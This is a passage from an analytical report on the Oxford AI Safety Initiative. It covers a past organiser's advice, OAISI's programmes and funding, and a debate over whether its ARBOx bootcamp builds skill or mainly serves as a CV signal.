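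cb recommended treating energy and motivation as facts to plan around, with no blame attached, and admitted that this was "pretty unhelpful" as advice. The practical part is to tell the team early enough for it to drop something. cb thought that a narrower group might have started what they called a success spiral, in which doing a few things well makes an organiser more excited, and so able to do more. Their own year had gone the other way. The other organisers could not easily lighten a load that cb had not told them about, although it is possible that some had noticed and would describe the year differently.

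cb ended with smaller tips, including one on time. They had kept underestimating how long tasks would take, administration above all, even after they began tracking their hours. They suggested making a reasonable estimate and then doubling or tripling it. By that rule, an organiser who expects the group to take four hours a week should plan for eight to twelve. cb also found it useful to track how draining a task felt, since two jobs that take the same number of hours can leave an organiser with very different amounts of energy for the rest of the week.

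## What does the Oxford AI Safety Initiative do now, and how well does it work?

OAISI, which split from OxAI in summer 2024, supports people in Oxford who already work on AI safety and brings in new ones, mainly Oxford students. It concentrates on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and its work covers technical research and governance (the laws, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use AI). Some of its activities suit experienced researchers, and others assume no technical knowledge.

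This is broader than the Hub's focus on technical researchers. OAISI has also widened its own aims a little. In an earlier version of them, on its *About* page, OAISI described the need for such an organisation as greatest "at the undergraduate level". The newer version omits that phrase.

OAISI began with a committee of students and advertised for its first employee in June 2025. The *Operations manager* advert offered a full-time job managing daily operations and finances, coordinating fellowships and events, and handling outreach. Juliana Eberschlag was OAISI's programme manager in the 2025–26 academic year, working on operations, community building and programme design. This was probably the advertised job under a slightly different title.

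The foundation Good Ventures, which funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, reports that Open Philanthropy also recommended two grants to OAISI, totalling £23,575 (about $30,520), for access to a shared office in Oxford. The total is more than twice what the student Hub received in 2022, but it covers only the office, so the manager's salary presumably comes from elsewhere.

### Programmes in term

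In early 2025, OAISI replaced the previous term's course on AI safety strategy with an introductory fellowship. Fellows met for two hours a week for six weeks, in groups of five to eight with a facilitator. In the first three weeks, everyone covered the main arguments about risks from advanced AI. Fellows accepted for the second half then studied ways to reduce those risks in a technical or governance group, depending on their background and interests.

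The fellows did all their reading in the session, which halved the weekly commitment compared with the Hub's AGISF course. Nobody could fall behind, and the facilitator could assume that everyone had just read the same text. But the reading and discussion had to fit into two hours, so fellows must have covered much less material. The facilitators, whom OAISI paid by the hour, also arranged meeting times, printed the readings and brought snacks.

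Two weekly events were for people further along. On Monday evenings, researchers discussed new technical work over dinner, and people had to apply to join. On Thursday evenings, people worked on AI safety projects together in the computer science department, where OAISI supplied pizza and project ideas. OAISI later paused the Thursday sessions until autumn 2025. Arjun Khandelwal, who helped run them, called them a coworking group. They resemble the Hub's Labs but have no supervising researcher, which makes them far easier to organise and probably less useful to a student who doesn't yet know how to choose a research question.

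By spring 2026, OAISI's public calendar was mostly social. It listed two pub socials, three pizza picnics and two drop-in sessions for people applying to summer programmes in AI safety, but no talks. OAISI also provided volunteers for TAIS (2026), a one-day technical AI safety conference with room for 300 people, held in Oxford that May.

OAISI does not appear to have published attendance or completion figures for any of these activities. Only its bootcamp has public evidence about results.

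### ARBOx

ARBOx (Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford) is a free, full-time, two-week course. It uses a shortened version of the syllabus from ARENA, the London course in the engineering skills of AI safety research. ARENA takes four or five weeks, depending on whether participants attend an optional first week on the basics of neural networks (ARENA, 2026). ARENA's teaching material is a set of notebooks that mix explanation with programming exercises.

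The first ARBOx ran from 6 to 17 January 2025, according to OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024), and the second from 30 June to 11 July that year. The third probably took place in January 2026, and OAISI scheduled the fourth for 28 June to 10 July 2026. All these dates fall outside term.

A research manager at MATS who had taught on ARBOx gave the timetable for its second round in the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. Participants spent the first day on convolutional neural networks, a design long used for recognising images, and the second on transformers, the design behind today's language models. They spent the next three days on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do.

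Two of those days dealt with circuits, small groups of a model's parts that do one job together. An induction circuit continues a pattern that has already appeared. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" once, the circuit helps the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". Another circuit helps GPT-2 finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". In the second week, participants spent two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project. If each day lasted about six hours, as at ARENA, the course took about 60 hours, 1.5 times as long as a Labs project.

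Applicants need some linear algebra, Python and knowledge of AI safety, but they don't have to be Oxford students. OAISI warned in *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) that many more people met the technical requirements than there were places. It provides lunch for all participants and accommodation for those who live outside Oxford.

For the fourth round, OAISI considered adding a stream for generalists, people who would work on AI safety in non-research roles. It thought such careers were probably underrated. Participants would have practised forecasting, explaining AI risk to the public, judging grant proposals and planning new organisations, and finished with a project of their own. OAISI warned applicants that the stream might not run if too few suitable people applied, and later dropped it without giving a reason.

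### Do alumni succeed because of the course?

ARBOx alumni have gone on to MATS, LASR Labs, doctorates, and jobs at organisations including Anthropic and Redwood Research. OAISI does not say how many did so, or how many already had such plans. The second number matters for judging a course's effect. In the report on its fifth round, ARENA counted eight participants with confirmed offers of full-time work in technical AI safety, but said most of them had the offers before that round began.

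The MATS research manager argued that ARENA is useful mainly as a line on a CV that persuades later programmes an applicant is able. ARENA's exercises are small and have right answers that participants can check with the tests supplied, whereas a researcher has to decide what to try without knowing whether it will work. The manager wanted to make the notebooks an entry requirement and give participants four one-week research projects instead.

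Part of the evidence was that at least four ARBOx alumni had reached competitive fellowships: two at LASR Labs, one at MATS and one in Anthropic's fellows programme. JamesH, who helps run ARENA, replied that this was equally consistent with a structured course making people better applicants. The critic then conceded that "signaling" might be the wrong word. They suspected that all four had a very good chance of a fellowship anyway, because ARBOx and the fellowships select people in similar ways.

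That is a different claim, and it applies equally to LASR Labs' 90% figure. If ARBOx is a signal, it still helps its alumni, perhaps at the expense of equally able applicants who don't have it on their CVs. The critic still accepted that people work much harder at ARENA than they would at home, and recommended ARBOx over ARENA because it offered much of the value in 40% of the time.

James Lester, then OAISI's president, had worked on admissions and evaluation for the second and third rounds. He thought much of ARBOx's value came from giving participants confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which are hard to get from studying the notebooks alone. Two weeks might be enough for most of that benefit, which would explain why alumni of such a short course did well.

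On average, participants rated their agreement that ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills in machine learning for AI safety at 9.15 out of 10. They agreed much less with statements about the course's value as a signal. Of the 19 people who answered a question about the length of the second round, 14 were happy with it, five wanted a longer course and nobody wanted a shorter one.

Lester did not say which round the 9.15 came from. It probably isn't the average of those same 19 people, because whole-number scores from 19 people can average 9.11 or 9.16 but not 9.15. Scores from 20 people can average exactly 9.15, so one more person may have answered that question. The figure may also come from the third round or from several rounds together.

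The score is good evidence that participants valued the teaching, but weaker evidence against the critic. Someone can learn a lot in two weeks and still win a fellowship because of the name on their CV, or because they were already a strong candidate. Participants also rated the course on its last day, when most had not yet used it in an application and so could not easily judge how much it would help their CV. Lester acknowledged that ratings at the end of a programme can mislead, and said that OAISI was following up with participants after six months. OAISI does not appear to have published the results.

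One commenter, who had taken ARENA and later completed MATS, said that the ARENA exercises had not helped their research much and that AI coding agents could now handle many of the details in the notebooks. They most valued the confidence to pursue research, the people they met, the time in a shared office with AI safety researchers, and the validation of having won a place. This account supports Lester's view on confidence and the critic's view of the exercises. The point about coding agents has become stronger as the agents have improved.

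To settle the matter, OAISI would need to compare people who took ARBOx with similar people who did not. It could rank its applicants, admit the clear favourites, and draw lots for the last few places among those it found hard to separate. It could then follow both groups for a year and record how many fellowships they applied for and how many they won. Some fellowships would also need to judge a copy of each application with ARBOx removed. Each explanation predicts a different result for those who won a place in the draw:

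| What ARBOx mainly does | Applications sent | Success per application, ARBOx visible | Success per application, ARBOx hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds skill | About the same | Higher | Higher |
| Builds confidence | More | About the same | About the same |
| Acts as a signal | About the same | Higher | About the same |
| Picks people who would succeed anyway | About the same | About the same | About the same |

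The answer is probably a mixture, and the numbers would be small. For example, over several rounds, 20 people might win a place in the draw and 20 might lose, with ten of the winners and six of the losers later getting a fellowship. If those 16 fellowships fell at random among the 40 people, a gap at least that big would still appear about a third of the time. To distinguish an effect from chance, OAISI would need to pool many rounds or work with ARENA.

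JamesH said ARENA had already looked at applicants close to its cut-off and found that attending made a difference to them. ARENA has not published the analysis, and JamesH accepted that signalling could explain the result. Hiding the course's name from some selectors would test that explanation.

JamesH and the critic also disagreed about whether four weeks of research projects would do more good than ARENA. JamesH expected the projects would if participants already knew the ARENA material, but thought few people manage to learn it on their own. Lester wanted to see such projects as a next step after ARENA or ARBOx.

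### How OAISI compares with the earlier lessons

Several of OAISI's arrangements match what cb recommended after running the Oxford group. OAISI has not said that it took any of them from cb's post or the founders' account, so every match below is an inference. The first ARBOx finished a month before cb's post appeared, although cb may have given later organisers the same advice in person.

A paid programme manager helps with the shortage of organisers and the dull jobs that cb described. OAISI advertised the post as a way to reach more people early in their careers, so relief for the committee may have been a side effect. The arrangement depends on continued funding, and perhaps too much on one person, since Eberschlag hosted or co-hosted all seven events on the spring 2026 calendar.

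OAISI's *Current members* page for 2024–25 shows the kind of division of work that cb favoured, with separate owners for programmes. Lester helped run the introductory programmes, and Khandelwal helped run the project evenings. Any committee of five might divide its work this way, so cb's post may not be the reason.

**Preparing new leaders.** Lester spent a year on the committee before becoming president, and the previous president, Rohan Selva-Radov, stayed on as an adviser. cb had wished for a year of preparation like this. In 2024–25 Lester was in the first year of an MPhil, which normally takes two years, so OAISI probably needed another president by autumn 2026.

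ARBOx is a short, intensive course, which fits cb's advice to avoid long commitments. It has a fixed end, falls outside term and uses a syllabus that somebody else wrote. But ARENA was a more obvious model for OAISI, and Lester's stated reason for the length was that participants could fit the course in between New Year and the start of term.

OAISI now draws on people from a wider range of fields, as the founders had wanted. In February 2025, for example, it held the *Narrating AI Futures* symposium, where a journalist, a film director and an animator discussed how to communicate AI safety.

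This runs against cb's advice to serve one audience well. OAISI has a paid manager, which gives it more capacity than cb had, and it limits the drawbacks in sensible ways. The introductory fellowship separates its technical and governance students after three weeks, so a facilitator doesn't have to teach both at once. OAISI also told applicants that the generalist stream might not run, which is close to cb's advice to decide beforehand what would change a plan. But its published survey results all come from ARBOx, its most technical programme, so they can't show whether governance students were as well served as the programmers.
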